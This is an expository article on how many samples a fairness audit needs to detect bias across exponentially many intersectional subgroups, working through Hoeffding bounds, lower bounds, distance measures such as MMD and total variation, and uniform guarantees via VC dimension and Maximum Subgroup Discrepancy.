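# How many samples it takes to audit a model for bias across exponentially many subgroups

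## What a bias audit measures and how fast subgroups multiply

A bias audit checks whether a model's decisions are worse for some groups of people. The model might screen job applicants, score borrowers or predict which defendants will reoffend. The auditor collects cases, records what the model decides in each, and compares the results across groups, without retraining or repairing the model. The groups are defined by protected attributes, characteristics such as sex, race or age band on which unequal treatment is legally or ethically suspect. Many auditors work outside the company that owns the model. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the auditor can send inputs to the model and read its outputs but cannot look inside.

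An auditor almost never has data on everyone the model will be used on, so an audit's result is an estimate. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023) note in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* that earlier audits often did not report how uncertain their estimates were. Ordinary survey statistics can quantify that uncertainty for one or two large groups. This becomes harder when the auditor also cares about combinations of attributes, such as women over 60 with a disability. A subgroup is the set of people who share given values of one or more protected attributes. As attributes are added, the number of subgroups grows far faster than the number of attributes, and few people are available in each.

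### Two measures of disparity

Much of the theory starts from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018). In that paper, an auditor receives each sampled person's protected attributes, the model's decision, and the true outcome (for example, whether a borrower repaid). The auditor does not see the other features that went into the decision, such as data a credit scorer bought from a broker, and may not know that they exist. The auditor then either declares the model fair or names a subgroup that the model treats unfairly.

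Write D = 1 for a positive decision and g for a subgroup. Statistical parity requires equal rates of positive decisions, and a subgroup's departure from it is

|P(D = 1 | g) − P(D = 1)|.

If a lender approves 40% of all applicants and 25% of those in some subgroup, the gap is 15 percentage points, regardless of whether the applicants would have repaid.

The second measure does use the true outcome, y. It looks only at people for whom the correct answer was negative (y = 0) and compares how often the model wrongly gave them a positive one:

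|P(D = 1 | g, y = 0) − P(D = 1 | y = 0)|.

For a model that predicts reoffending, the false positive rate is the rate at which it flags people who go on to commit no crime. Being flagged is a burden, and a subgroup with a high false positive rate bears more than its share of the model's mistakes.

The choice between the two affects how much data the audit needs. As Singh and colleagues point out, an auditor can measure statistical parity without collecting true outcomes. An audit of error rates needs those outcomes and can use only part of the sample. If 60% of a subgroup has a negative true outcome, for example, 1,000 sampled people yield only 600 who count towards the false positive rate. In Singh and colleagues' example of an income-prediction model, an audit of true positive rates, which are measured only on people with y = 1, needed about 1.6 times as many samples as an audit of statistical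 parity.

Names and baselines vary between papers, which makes their numbers hard to compare. Kearns and colleagues call equal false positive rates "equal opportunity". *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), on training models to be fair to small subgroups, uses the same phrase for equal true positive rates. It also compares each subgroup with everyone outside it, while Kearns and colleagues compare each subgroup with the whole population. Ajarra and Basu take the largest difference between any two groups. For statistical parity, if a subgroup makes up a share p of the population, its gap from the overall rate equals (1 − p) times its gap from everyone else. Using the overall rate therefore shrinks the reported gap by only 1% for a subgroup that is 1% of the population, but by half for one that is half the population. Kearns and colleagues also multiply each gap by the subgroup's share,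 so that small subgroups count for less.

### A model that looks fair by race and by sex

Why bother with combinations? Kearns and colleagues answer with a toy example. Take a population split evenly by race (black or white) and, independently, by sex, and a classifier that accepts black men and white women and nobody else. The acceptance rates are:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
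| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier accepts every black man and no black woman, which is the largest possible difference between two acceptance rates. Yet an auditor who compares black with white applicants, or men with women, finds that every group has a 50% acceptance rate. If the true outcome is a coin flip unrelated to race and sex, false positive rates are also 50% for each race and each sex, but either 0% or 100% for each combination of the two. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering and stress that it can happen by accident. They found similar but less extreme violations in models trained on real data with standard machine learning methods.

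Kimberlé Crenshaw, an American legal scholar, named the underlying idea intersectionality in a 1989 article, *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*. She argued that courts that considered race and sex discrimination separately overlooked harms specific to black women.

The example extends to any number of attributes, so checking pairs is not enough. Take d independent yes-or-no attributes, each split evenly, and let the model accept a person exactly when an even number of the attributes are "yes". Any subgroup that leaves at least one attribute unspecified then has an acceptance rate of exactly 50%, because switching that attribute between "yes" and "no" reverses the model's decision. With ten attributes, an auditor could check every combination of nine and find no disparity. Real models are unlikely to behave this way, but checking at one level of detail can't logically rule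 out a problem at the next. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent bias audits mostly ignore intersections.

### Three ways to count subgroups

How many subgroups there are depends on which sets of people qualify. Suppose again that there are d yes-or-no attributes.

The narrowest subgroups, called cells, fix the value of every attribute. There are 2^d cells, and every person belongs to exactly one.

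A conjunction can leave attributes unspecified. "Black women", for example, specifies race and sex but not age or disability. Each of the d yes-or-no attributes can be yes, no or unspecified, which makes 3^d conjunctions, including the one that specifies nothing and so contains the whole population. Conjunctions overlap heavily. Each person belongs to 2^d of them, because each attribute is either set to that person's value or left unspecified.

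The broadest definition allows any union of cells, such as "black men or white women". Each of the 2^d cells is either in the union or out of it, so there are 2^(2^d) unions, including the empty one.

| d | Cells, 2^d | Conjunctions, 3^d | Unions of cells, 2^(2^d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3,486,784,401 | a number with 315,653 digits |

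Most conjunctions define small subgroups. With ten independent, evenly split binary attributes, 180 conjunctions fix exactly two attributes and each covers a quarter of the population, while 15,360 fix exactly seven and each covers less than 1%.

Real attributes often have more than two values, which makes the number of subgroups grow faster. Ten age bands, for example, give eleven options, one for each band and one for leaving age open. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) reports subgroup counts for US census data. A Californian income dataset with four protected attributes (age, place of birth, sex and race) had 1,229 subgroups. A comparison of the populations of Hawaii and Maine on 14 attributes had 5,772,124,799, in a dataset of 13,837 people. That is more than 400,000 subgroups per person, so the great majority must be empty or nearly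 so.

Few researchers try to audit every possible set of people. Besides the number of sets, the problem is that any model that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it was mistaken about. Kearns and colleagues regard a complaint on behalf of such a set, chosen after seeing the errors, as a form of overfitting. They ask for fairness to subgroups with some structure, such as conjunctions, or the people for whom a weighted sum of attributes passes a cutoff. Němeček and colleagues prefer conjunctions in both papers, partly because a regulator can tell who is affected from a finding about "women over 60", but may not be able to from a weighted sum.

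### How many people it takes to estimate one rate

Sample complexity is the number of samples needed to estimate or test a quantity to a stated precision with a stated confidence. The simplest case is estimating a single rate in a single subgroup. The auditor draws n people at random from the subgroup and estimates its true approval rate from the fraction of them the model approves. The auditor also chooses a tolerated error, ε, and the highest acceptable probability, δ, that the estimate is off by more than ε.

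Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, connects n to both. In the form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, it bounds the chance that a sum of independent, bounded random quantities strays far from its expected value. Each decision here is 0 or 1, and an error of ε in the average is an error of nε in the sum, so the bound becomes

P(|estimate − true rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

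Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence (ε = 0.05, δ = 0.05), this comes to 738 people. Halving the tolerated error to 2.5 points quadruples the number to 2,952, and an error of 1 point takes 18,445. Cutting the chance of failure fifty-fold, from 5% to 0.1%, only about doubles the original 738, to 1,521, because the required number grows with the logarithm of 1/δ.

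The formula holds for any true rate, so it overestimates the number of people needed when that rate is close to 0 or 1. It also covers only one rate, while a disparity is the difference between two. To estimate the difference between two groups to within 5 points, an auditor can estimate each group's rate to within 2.5 points and split the 5% chance of failure between the two estimates, which takes 3,506 people from each group. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) uses this random sampling method, which needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, as the baseline that a more efficient audit should improve on.

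All these people have to come from inside the subgroup. With only 20 of them and 95% confidence, the formula guarantees the rate only to within about 30 percentage points. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* takes its title from the point at which the uncertainty exceeds the disparity that the auditor is trying to measure. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) emphasises that in the smallest subgroups even the most lopsided result is inconclusive. Suppose a model refuses half of all applicants, and a subgroup has four members in the sample. The model would refuse all four by chance one time in sixteen, which is too often for the conventional 5% threshold. The sample would need at least five members of the subgroup, all refused, to meet that threshold.

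### Four different costs

In Hoeffding's bound, n is the number of people sampled. Other papers on auditing use "sample complexity" to mean something else, so a result that looks like a large reduction in sample size may be a reduction in a different quantity.

For rare subgroups, the audit requirement that matters most is the number of people sampled, which can be defined in more than one way. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) defines sample complexity as the minimum number of people needed from each of two protected groups. If that minimum is 738 and one group is 5% of the population, an auditor who samples the public at random will need about 14,760 people to meet it.

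A query is one request to the model for its output on a chosen input. In the simplest audit each person requires one query, but the number of people and the number of queries can differ. An auditor with a log of past decisions already has people and needs no queries, while one who sends a hiring model thousands of invented CVs makes queries without recruiting anybody. Yan and Zhang count only queries, and assume that the auditor already knows the make-up of the population or can draw on an unlimited supply of people for whom the model's decisions are still unknown. Ajarra and Basu's sample complexity guarantees also concern queries, which their auditor selects from an existing pool of people. Singh and colleagues note that surveys, bought data and model access can all be expensive. Which expense is largest depends on the audit, and a method that needs few queries doesn't help an auditor who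 cannot find enough people in a rare cell.

Comparing cells is a third kind of work. *Sample Complexity of Bias Detection with Subsampled Point-to-Subspace Distances* (Martinez Matilla and Marecek, 2025) starts from two finished histograms, one for a subgroup and one for a reference population, and examines how many of their bars an auditor must compare. One example uses records from COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Ten score levels crossed with ten age bands make 100 bars, and each further attribute multiplies that number. The "samples" in the paper's theorem are bars picked at random. Checking fewer bars saves comparisons, but it doesn't reduce the number of people whose data went into the histograms.

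The last of the four is computing time, which is always at least the number of samples a method has to read. Martinez Matilla and Marecek and the 2025 paper by Němeček and colleagues both build on this to warn of doubly exponential running times. Even a modest dataset can take impractically long to search. Checking subgroups one by one takes time proportional to their number, and 20 yes-or-no attributes give about 3.5 billion conjunctions, however few people are in the data. A method can also need few queries but too much computation. Yan and Zhang describe a deterministic procedure that no other deterministic procedure can beat on worst-case queries, but choosing its next query is computationally intractable.

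## Proofs that testing each subgroup separately is expensive

The simplest way to audit many subgroups is to audit each one separately. The auditor samples enough people from every cell to estimate its approval rate, then looks for rates that stand out. For a single cell, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 738 people are enough to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Auditing every cell takes more than 738 times the number of cells, because all the estimates have to be right at once.

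### The cost of the direct method

With 1,024 cells and a 5% chance of failure in each, the guarantee allows about 51 bad estimates. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious, and for approval rates near 50% the expected number is closer to seven, but seven wrong cells are enough to produce seven false accusations. The usual remedy relies on the fact that the chance of at least one failure is never larger than the sum of the separate chances. An auditor who wants at most a probability δ of any failure among K cells can therefore allow each cell δ/K. Statisticians call this a Bonferroni correction. Each cell then needs

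n = ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

people. With ε = δ = 0.05 and ten yes-or-no attributes, that is 2,125 people per cell and about 2.2 million in all. With 20 attributes it is 3,511 per cell and about 3.7 billion in all, not far short of half the world's population. Comparing each cell with the overall approval rate adds almost nothing to these numbers, since the auditor estimates the overall rate from the whole sample.

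The totals assume that the auditor can fill each cell to its quota and then stop, which isn't possible when sampling the public at random. Even if all 1,024 cells are equally common, some will fall below quota by chance, and the auditor needs about 9% more people to be reasonably sure of filling every one. Unequal cells require far more people, because finding 2,125 members of a cell with share p takes a sample of about 2,125/p. Suppose the ten attributes are independent. If nine split the population evenly and the tenth, perhaps a rare disability, applies to 1% of people, half of the cells each have a share of 1 in 51,200, and the audit needs about 109 million people, 50 times as many as before. If each attribute instead applies to 20% of people, the cell with all ten has a share of about 1 in 9.8 million. The whole world would contain roughly 800 such people, so no sample could be large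 enough.

Existing datasets run short of samples much sooner. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, looked at Adult, an income dataset researchers often use to test fairness methods. Some groups defined by race and gender have fewer than 50 members, and many defined by race and ten-year age band have only one.

### Gaps that appear by chance

An auditor with too little data can still calculate a rate for every cell, and the results will look like bias. Suppose a model approves people with probability one half in every cell, and the auditor has data on 100 people in each of 1,024 cells. Each cell's observed rate will typically miss 50% by about 5 points, but the largest miss will average about 17 points. The auditor will therefore find some cell where the model approved about 67 people out of 100, or only 33. The lowest rate will be about half the highest. A conventional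 5% significance test on each cell would flag around 50 cells, all of them false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the auditor would have to disregard gaps smaller than about 20 points.

With ten people per cell, the auditor should expect about two cells in which this perfectly fair model approved everybody or nobody.

How the auditor divides people up matters as much as how many there are. If the same 102,400 people were split only by sex into two equal groups, the same model would show a gap from the overall rate of about a tenth of a percentage point. An auditor who compared the two results might conclude that the model is fair by sex and badly biased across intersections. Lum and colleagues warn that in this kind of comparison, the attribute with more small categories looks worse because its categories are small.

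They also show that the problem affects most of the usual summary measures. The mean absolute deviation averages |Y − Ȳ| over the cells, where Y is a cell's observed rate and Ȳ is the average of the observed rates. Random errors push Y up as often as down, but they don't cancel once the auditor takes absolute values, because an error in either direction can then count as disparity. It follows from Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of convex functions such as the absolute value, that the expected measurement exceeds the true disparity. The same argument applies to the largest gap from the average.

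On average, the measured variance of rates across cells equals the true variance plus the cells' average sampling variance. With 100 people per cell and rates near 50%, the sampling variance is 0.0025, a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A model with no disparity would therefore seem to vary by 5 points from cell to cell, and one whose true rates varied by 5 points would seem to vary by about 7.

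Subtracting the estimated sampling variance removes the excess but doesn't provide a reliable margin of error. Analysts often get one by bootstrapping, drawing new samples from the data with replacement and recalculating the measure each time. Each redraw adds more sampling noise, so even the corrected measure comes out too high on the redrawn data. Lum and colleagues propose subtracting the variance from both the original sampling and the redraw, and in their simulations the resulting intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. On the Adult dataset, uncorrected measures indicated statistically significant disparities between groups, but the corrected measure did not.

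That finding doesn't show that the model is fair, because in groups this small, chance could hide a large disparity as easily as it could create the appearance of one. A corrected variance measures how much treatment varies across all the cells, but it doesn't identify the cell that fares worst, which the direct method tries to do. Dropping small groups from the analysis, a common alternative, is worse in both respects. As the paper points out, it excludes people who may already be marginalised.

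### Why a cleverer test doesn't help

Perhaps the direct method is just wasteful. It estimates every cell's rate, when the auditor may only want to know whether any cell has a large gap. Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, in *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing*, study this easier task. Their auditor draws people at random from K equally common groups and must decide between two possibilities: either every group has the same rate, or the worst-case gap is at least ε. They prove that any test with a 1% chance of error needs

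n = Ω(K/ε²)

people, where Ω means "at least some constant times". The constant doesn't depend on K or ε, so doubling the number of groups doubles the requirement, whatever the auditor does with the data.

The proof compares two worlds. In one, the model approves half of every group. The other is identical except that the approval rate in one group, g₁, is higher by εK/(K − 1). The factor K/(K − 1) makes the gap between g₁'s rate and the overall rate exactly ε, because raising g₁'s rate also raises the overall rate slightly. The auditor must determine which world produced the data. Only people from g₁ give any information about this, and a randomly sampled person belongs to g₁ with probability 1/K.

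To measure how hard the worlds are to tell apart, the proof uses the Hellinger distance, a measure of how little two probability distributions overlap. It suits this purpose because the overlap for n independent people is the overlap for one person raised to the power n. For one person the overlap is at least 1 − 2ε²/K, very close to complete. A result known as Le Cam's lemma then limits what any decision rule can achieve. If the error rate is the average of the rule's false-alarm rate and its miss rate, then

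error rate ≥ ½ · [1 − √(2 · (1 − (1 − 2ε²/K)ⁿ))].

When n is much smaller than K/ε², the term (1 − 2ε²/K)ⁿ is close to 1, so the auditor's error rate is close to 50%, the rate from flipping a coin.

The bound holds even if the auditor knows which group to suspect. The appendix specifies both worlds completely, including the identity of g₁, and Le Cam's lemma covers the best possible rule for telling them apart. That rule can ignore everyone outside g₁, but the auditor still has to sample about K people to find each member. The same argument works for a group of any other size, with 1/K replaced by the group's share p, and the number of samples required is then proportional to 1/(pε²).

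So, under random sampling, the factor K comes from the rarity of each cell. Having many cells to check adds only the logarithm in the Bonferroni correction. Hoeffding's formula shows the size of each effect, for equally common cells and the same 5-point error and 95% confidence:

| Yes-or-no attributes | One named cell, recruiting its members directly | One named cell, sampling the public at random | Every cell, sampling the public at random |
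|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 738 | about 756,000 | about 2.2 million |
| 20 | 738 | about 774 million | about 3.7 billion |

Rarity multiplies the number of samples needed by 1,024 in the first row and by more than a million in the second. Checking every cell instead of one multiplies it by a further 2.9 and 4.8, respectively. Testing all the conjunctions also adds relatively few samples. Ten attributes give 59,049 conjunctions, but each contains at least one whole cell, so about 2,935 people per cell, or 3 million in total, are enough to cover them all.

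The logarithm would remain even without the Bonferroni correction, because the largest chance gap among K fair cells grows roughly with the square root of ln K. A real gap in an unknown cell has to stand out against that chance gap.

Rarity no longer matters if the auditor can recruit people from a chosen cell, or invent applicants with any attributes and submit them to the model. Testing one cell named in advance as a suspect then takes 738 people or queries. Without a suspect, the auditor must still test every cell, at 2,125 people or queries each, and the total is again 2.2 million. In this setting, the total is large because there are so many cells. A tip about which cell to check is therefore very useful to this auditor, but not very useful to one who is limited to a random sample.

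### What 50,000 people can support

The error formula also limits how many groups an audit can cover with a fixed number of people. For 50,000 people, a gap of ε = 0.1 and a tolerated error rate of 45%, Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculate a limit of at most 2^17.6 groups, about 199,000. They conclude that, without further assumptions about the data, 50,000 people are too few to reliably audit a model for worst-case gaps across 18 yes-or-no attributes.

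Allowing a 45% error rate is very lenient. With 5% in the same formula, the limit falls to about 1,930 groups (2^10.9), which is enough for ten attributes but not eleven. Even this limit is too high, because the proof rounds the overlap down. For ε = 0.1, each person reduces the overlap by about 0.005/K, rather than the 0.02/K used in the formula. The exact value lowers the limit to about 490 groups, enough for eight attributes.

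These limits show which audits must fail, but an audit below the limit may also fail. To guarantee success, the auditor can return to the direct method and estimate every rate to within 5 points, which is enough to distinguish a gap of zero from a gap of 10 points. With five attributes, which give 32 cells, this takes about 45,800 people if the cells are equally common. A sample of 50,000 people is therefore large enough for five attributes and too small for nine, but these results don't settle whether it is enough for six, seven or eight. If some cells were rarer than others, both the five and the nine would be lower.

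These results apply to the worst-case gap, which counts a disparity in full however few people it affects. The same paper also proposes the CVaR gap, an average over the worst-treated groups, which takes fewer samples to test.

### Whether the cost is doubly exponential

Martinez Matilla and Marecek, as well as Němeček and colleagues, warn of doubly exponential running times, which suggests that running time grows much faster than the number of cells. They reason that there are exponentially many subgroups, and that the auditor compares each one with a reference population using a statistical distance that needs exponentially many samples, all of which take time to read.

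Let d be the number of protected attributes and m the number of features that the auditor compares within each subgroup. There are 2^d subgroups and each needs about 2^m samples, so the total is about 2^d · 2^m = 2^(d+m), which is a single exponential. For d = m = 10, that is about a million samples. The number of unions of cells, 2^(2^d), is a double exponential, and for d = 10 it is already 2^1024. Adding one attribute doubles the number of samples but squares the number of unions. Counting conjunctions instead of cells changes 2^d to 3^d, which is still a single exponential.

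The product also overstates how many samples the most common kind of audit needs. An auditor who checks approval decisions compares one yes-or-no output per subgroup, so m is 1. The second exponential factor appears only when the auditor compares whole distributions of features, for example to check whether a training dataset resembles the population it is supposed to represent.

A double exponential could also arise if an auditor counted every union of cells as a subgroup and checked the unions one at a time, or if the auditor gave exponentially many samples to an algorithm whose running time is exponential in the amount of data. Neither paper shows that an auditor has to do either. Exact algorithms for the Wasserstein distance, one of the resource-intensive distances the papers discuss, typically take time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of points. For 2^m points, that is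 2^(3m), which is still a single exponential.

The term has nevertheless spread to software. Němeček and colleagues propose Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy (MSD) as an alternative, and HumanCompatible's *Bias Detection*, the documentation of a toolkit for calculating MSD, calls the set of subgroups to search doubly exponential. But MSD searches only conjunctions, so the number of subgroups is singly exponential.

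### Distances that need data from every cell

Some distances between populations do require a singly exponential number of samples to measure. The easiest to understand is total variation, which is half the sum, over all cells, of the absolute difference between a cell's shares in the two populations. It is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with no cell in common.

Total variation can equivalently be defined as the largest difference between the shares of the two populations that fall in any one union of cells. It therefore covers the broadest family of subgroups, all 2^(2^d) unions, but an auditor doesn't have to search through them. The union with the largest difference consists of every cell that is more common in the first population than in the second, and for ten attributes an auditor can find it with 1,024 comparisons.

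The amount of data is a bigger obstacle than the search. As in the chance-gap problem, each cell's observed share is slightly wrong, and these errors accumulate because total variation adds up absolute differences. Suppose an auditor draws two samples of n people from the same population, with K equally common cells, so the true distance is 0. If there are plenty of people in each cell, the measured distance is about √(K/(πn)), which is 0.18 for ten attributes and n = 10,000. With 20 attributes and the same n, most cells are empty and the formula no longer applies. The two samples then share almost no cells, and the measured distance is about 0.99. To bring the false distance down to 0.05, the auditor would need about 130,000 people per sample for ten attributes and 134 million for 20.

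The Wasserstein distance takes account of how different the cells are. If one population is pictured as piles of earth and the other as holes, the distance is the least work needed to fill the holes, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it travels. Martinez Matilla and Marecek note that it is also called the earth mover's distance. Under this measure, shifting people from the 40–49 age band to the 80–89 band counts for more than shifting them to the 50–59 band, whereas total variation treats the two shifts alike.

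The data requirement comes from the gaps between sampled points. When an auditor describes n people by m continuous features, each scaled from 0 to 1, each person's nearest neighbor is typically about n^(−1/m) away. Two samples from the same population therefore don't line up, and the measured distance between them stays around that size even though the true distance between their distributions is 0. With 10,000 people and ten features, n^(−1/m) is about 0.4. Halving it takes 2^m times as many people, or 1,024 times for ten features. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality.

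Němeček and colleagues compare such requirements in a table, and two of its entries in the February 2025 text need correcting. One gives an infinite number of samples for Wasserstein-1, the version of the Wasserstein distance in which the work of moving probability is proportional to how far it moves. The paper cited for this entry is about what a computer can calculate in principle, not how many people an auditor must sample. With finitely many cells, the number can't be infinite. The amount of probability that has to move equals the total variation, so the Wasserstein-1 distance is at most the total variation multiplied by the greatest distance between two cells. A sample large enough to estimate the total variation accurately therefore also limits the error in the Wasserstein-1 distance.

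### A distance that doesn't need exponential data

The other entry concerns maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which the table lists as needing exponentially many samples. MMD starts from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two people are. Averaging the scores gives

MMD² = (average similarity within population A) + (average similarity within population B) − 2 · (average similarity between A and B).

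If the two populations are the same, the three averages are equal and MMD is 0.

The table cites *Minimax Estimation of Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Radial Kernels* (Tolstikhin, Sriperumbudur and Schölkopf, 2016) for the exponential requirement, but the paper shows the opposite. With n people from each population, the error of the standard estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the kernel is bounded, the constant factor depends only on that bound, not on the number of attributes or the populations. For a kernel that never exceeds 1, the root-mean-square error is at most √(2/n), so 800 people from each population are enough for an error of 0.05, whether there are ten attributes or a thousand.

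The paper's main results are lower bounds, which show that no other estimator can improve on the 1/√n rate. The first bound includes the number of dimensions, which may be the source of the confusion. It puts a lower limit on the worst-case error that is proportional to 1/√(d + 1), where d is the dimension. This limit gets weaker as the dimension grows, so it can't imply that more dimensions require exponentially more data. Tolstikhin and colleagues call the dependence on dimension superfluous and remove it in their second theorem. Martinez Matilla and Marecek cite the same paper more cautiously, as support for the view that the sample complexity of MMD depends on dimension in a complicated way, but the second theorem doesn't support that either.

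The 2016 lower bounds covered numerical features and kernels that depend only on the distance between two points. *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó, 2026) proves that 1/√n is also the best possible rate for data in general spaces, under mild conditions on the kernel. HumanCompatible's documentation still puts MMD in the same exponential class as total variation and the Wasserstein distance.

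An accurate estimate of MMD may still be a poor measure of intersectional bias. In their experiments, Němeček and colleagues found that MMD settled about as quickly as MSD as the sample grew. Their kernel scores two people by the fraction of attributes on which they match. With this kernel, MMD depends only on how common each value of each attribute is. The earlier classifier accepts only black men and white women, so the accepted and rejected groups have no cell in common and their total variation is 1. But each group is half black and half male, so this MMD is 0.

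Other kernels, such as the widely used Gaussian kernel, do respond to combinations of attributes, but a difference in a rare cell still produces only a small MMD. For any kernel that never exceeds 1, MMD is at most twice the total variation. Suppose two populations are identical except that one is missing a cell that makes up 1/1,024 of the other, and its remaining cells are slightly larger to compensate. The total variation is 1/1,024, so MMD can't exceed 0.002. An auditor would need to sample about half a million people from each population before the bound on the typical error, √(2/n), fell to 0.002.

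## Proofs that one sample can serve every subgroup

Estimating the acceptance rate in each of the 1,024 cells formed by ten attributes takes about 2.2 million people. A related quantity is the fraction of the whole population that both belongs to a given subgroup and receives a positive decision. With the same tolerated error and confidence, about 2,935 people are enough to estimate this fraction for all 59,049 conjunctions of those attributes.

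That fraction is the joint probability P(g, D = 1). If black women make up 6% of applicants and the model accepts a third of those women, it is 2%. Everyone in the sample helps estimate it, because a person who isn't an accepted black woman is also evidence of how common accepted black women are. But an estimate of the acceptance rate among black women can use only the black women in the sample.

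### The union bound

For a single subgroup, the auditor scores each of n sampled people 1 if they belong to the subgroup and the model accepts them, and 0 otherwise. The average score estimates the joint probability of membership and acceptance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is off by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²).

The auditor then reuses the same n people for every other conjunction. The estimates depend on each other, since a woman over 60 counts towards both "women" and "women over 60". This doesn't matter, because the addition rule behind the Bonferroni correction, also called the union bound, holds for dependent estimates too. With 3^d conjunctions,

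P(any estimate misses by ε or more) ≤ 3^d · 2·exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2·3^d/δ) / (2ε²) = (d·ln 3 + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²).

With ε = δ = 0.05, the required sample size n is about 2,935 people for 10 attributes, 5,133 for 20 and 22,710 for 100. The number of conjunctions grows exponentially with the number of attributes d, but n grows only linearly because it depends on the logarithm of that number. Each extra attribute triples the number of estimates that could fail, and adding 220 people offsets this by cutting each estimate's chance of failing to a third.

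Kearns and colleagues also note in a footnote that a sample of order d/ε² can estimate 2^d averages to within ε. They conclude that the main obstacle to auditing many subgroups is computing time.

### Multiplying each gap by the subgroup's share

Joint probabilities are what an auditor needs to check the fairness definition that Kearns and colleagues use. They call a model γ-fair for statistical parity if, for every subgroup g,

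P(g) · |P(D = 1 | g) − P(D = 1)| ≤ γ.

The left-hand side is the size-weighted gap. A lender's 15-point gap becomes 1.5 points if the subgroup is 10% of applicants and 0.015 points if it is 0.1%. The size-weighted gap is at most 25 points, reached when a model accepts everyone in one half of the population and nobody in the other, so a limit of 5 points is less strict than it may seem.

For false positive rates, the weight is P(g, y = 0), the fraction of the population that is in the subgroup and has a negative true outcome. If a subgroup is 10% of the population and 60% of its members have a negative true outcome, its weight is 6%.

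Multiplying out the definition removes the division by the subgroup's share. Write r for the overall acceptance rate, a for P(g, D = 1) and b for P(g, D = 0), the joint probability of belonging to the subgroup and being rejected. The size-weighted gap is then

|(1 − r)·a − r·b|.

If the auditor's estimates of a, b and r are all within ε of the truth, this expression is within ε(1 + p) of its true value, where p is the subgroup's share. Estimating b as well as a doubles the number of estimates, which adds 139 people to the required sample however many attributes there are. For ten attributes, 3,074 people are enough to measure every size-weighted gap to within 10 points, and those of small subgroups to within little more than 5.

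### Infinitely many subgroups

The union bound gives no finite sample size when there are infinitely many subgroups, as happens when any cutoff on income, or on a weighted sum of attributes, defines a subgroup. But in a finite sample, many of these subgroups contain exactly the same people. For example, the groups "older than t", for every possible age t, pick out only 101 different sets from a sample of 100 people of different ages. Proofs for infinitely many subgroups therefore replace the number of subgroups with the number of different sets that those subgroups can pick out of a sample.

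VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how quickly that number grows. It is the size of the largest group of people from which the family can pick out every possible subset. The family "older than t" has VC dimension 1, because it can never pick out only the younger of two people. The family of subgroups defined by a cutoff on a weighted sum of d numerical attributes has VC dimension d + 1. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a family of VC dimension v picks out at most about n^v different sets from n people. The logarithm of n^v is v·ln n, which replaces d·ln 3 in the union bound.

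Kearns and colleagues use this to prove a uniform guarantee, a bound on the estimation error that holds for all subgroups at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, every size-weighted gap in a sample of n people differs from its true value by at most an amount of order

√((V·log n + log(1/δ)) / n),

up to logarithmic factors. V is the VC dimension of the subgroups plus that of the family of models under consideration. Their proof looks at the sets of people who belong to a subgroup g and whom a model h accepts. The number of such sets is at most the number that the subgroups can pick out multiplied by the number that the models can pick out, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. An auditor checking one fixed model can drop the models' part. Somebody who uses the sample to choose a model can't.

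These bounds describe how the error shrinks as the sample grows better than they predict its size. Kearns and colleagues tested their training method on 1,994 US communities, with subgroups defined by weighted sums of 18 attributes. These subgroups have a VC dimension of 19, so the bound is about √(19/1,994), or 0.1, before any constants or logarithms. Yet the least fair model on their reported trade-off curve had a size-weighted gap of only about 0.025. They treated the 1,994 communities as the whole population, so their results didn't depend on the bound. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives auditors a more practical method, which uses the bootstrap to bound disparities in many subgroups at once, even infinitely many, and to flag some groups and certify others.

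### Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy

The same argument applies to comparisons between two populations, such as a training dataset and the public. In their 2025 paper, Němeček and colleagues define Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy (MSD) as the largest difference between the shares that any conjunction has in populations A and B:

MSD(A, B) = max over conjunctions g of |P_A(g) − P_B(g)|.

Their main theorem concerns samples from both populations, the smaller of which has N people. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

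true MSD ≤ observed MSD + 4·√((2d + ln(2/δ)) / (2N)).

The proof starts with a single conjunction, whose true difference is at most the observed difference plus the errors in its shares of A and B. The true MSD is therefore at most the observed MSD plus the largest error in each sample. A union bound over the 3^d conjunctions bounds both of these largest errors, and the proof rounds ln(3^d) up to 2d. Swapping "true" and "observed" gives a matching lower bound.

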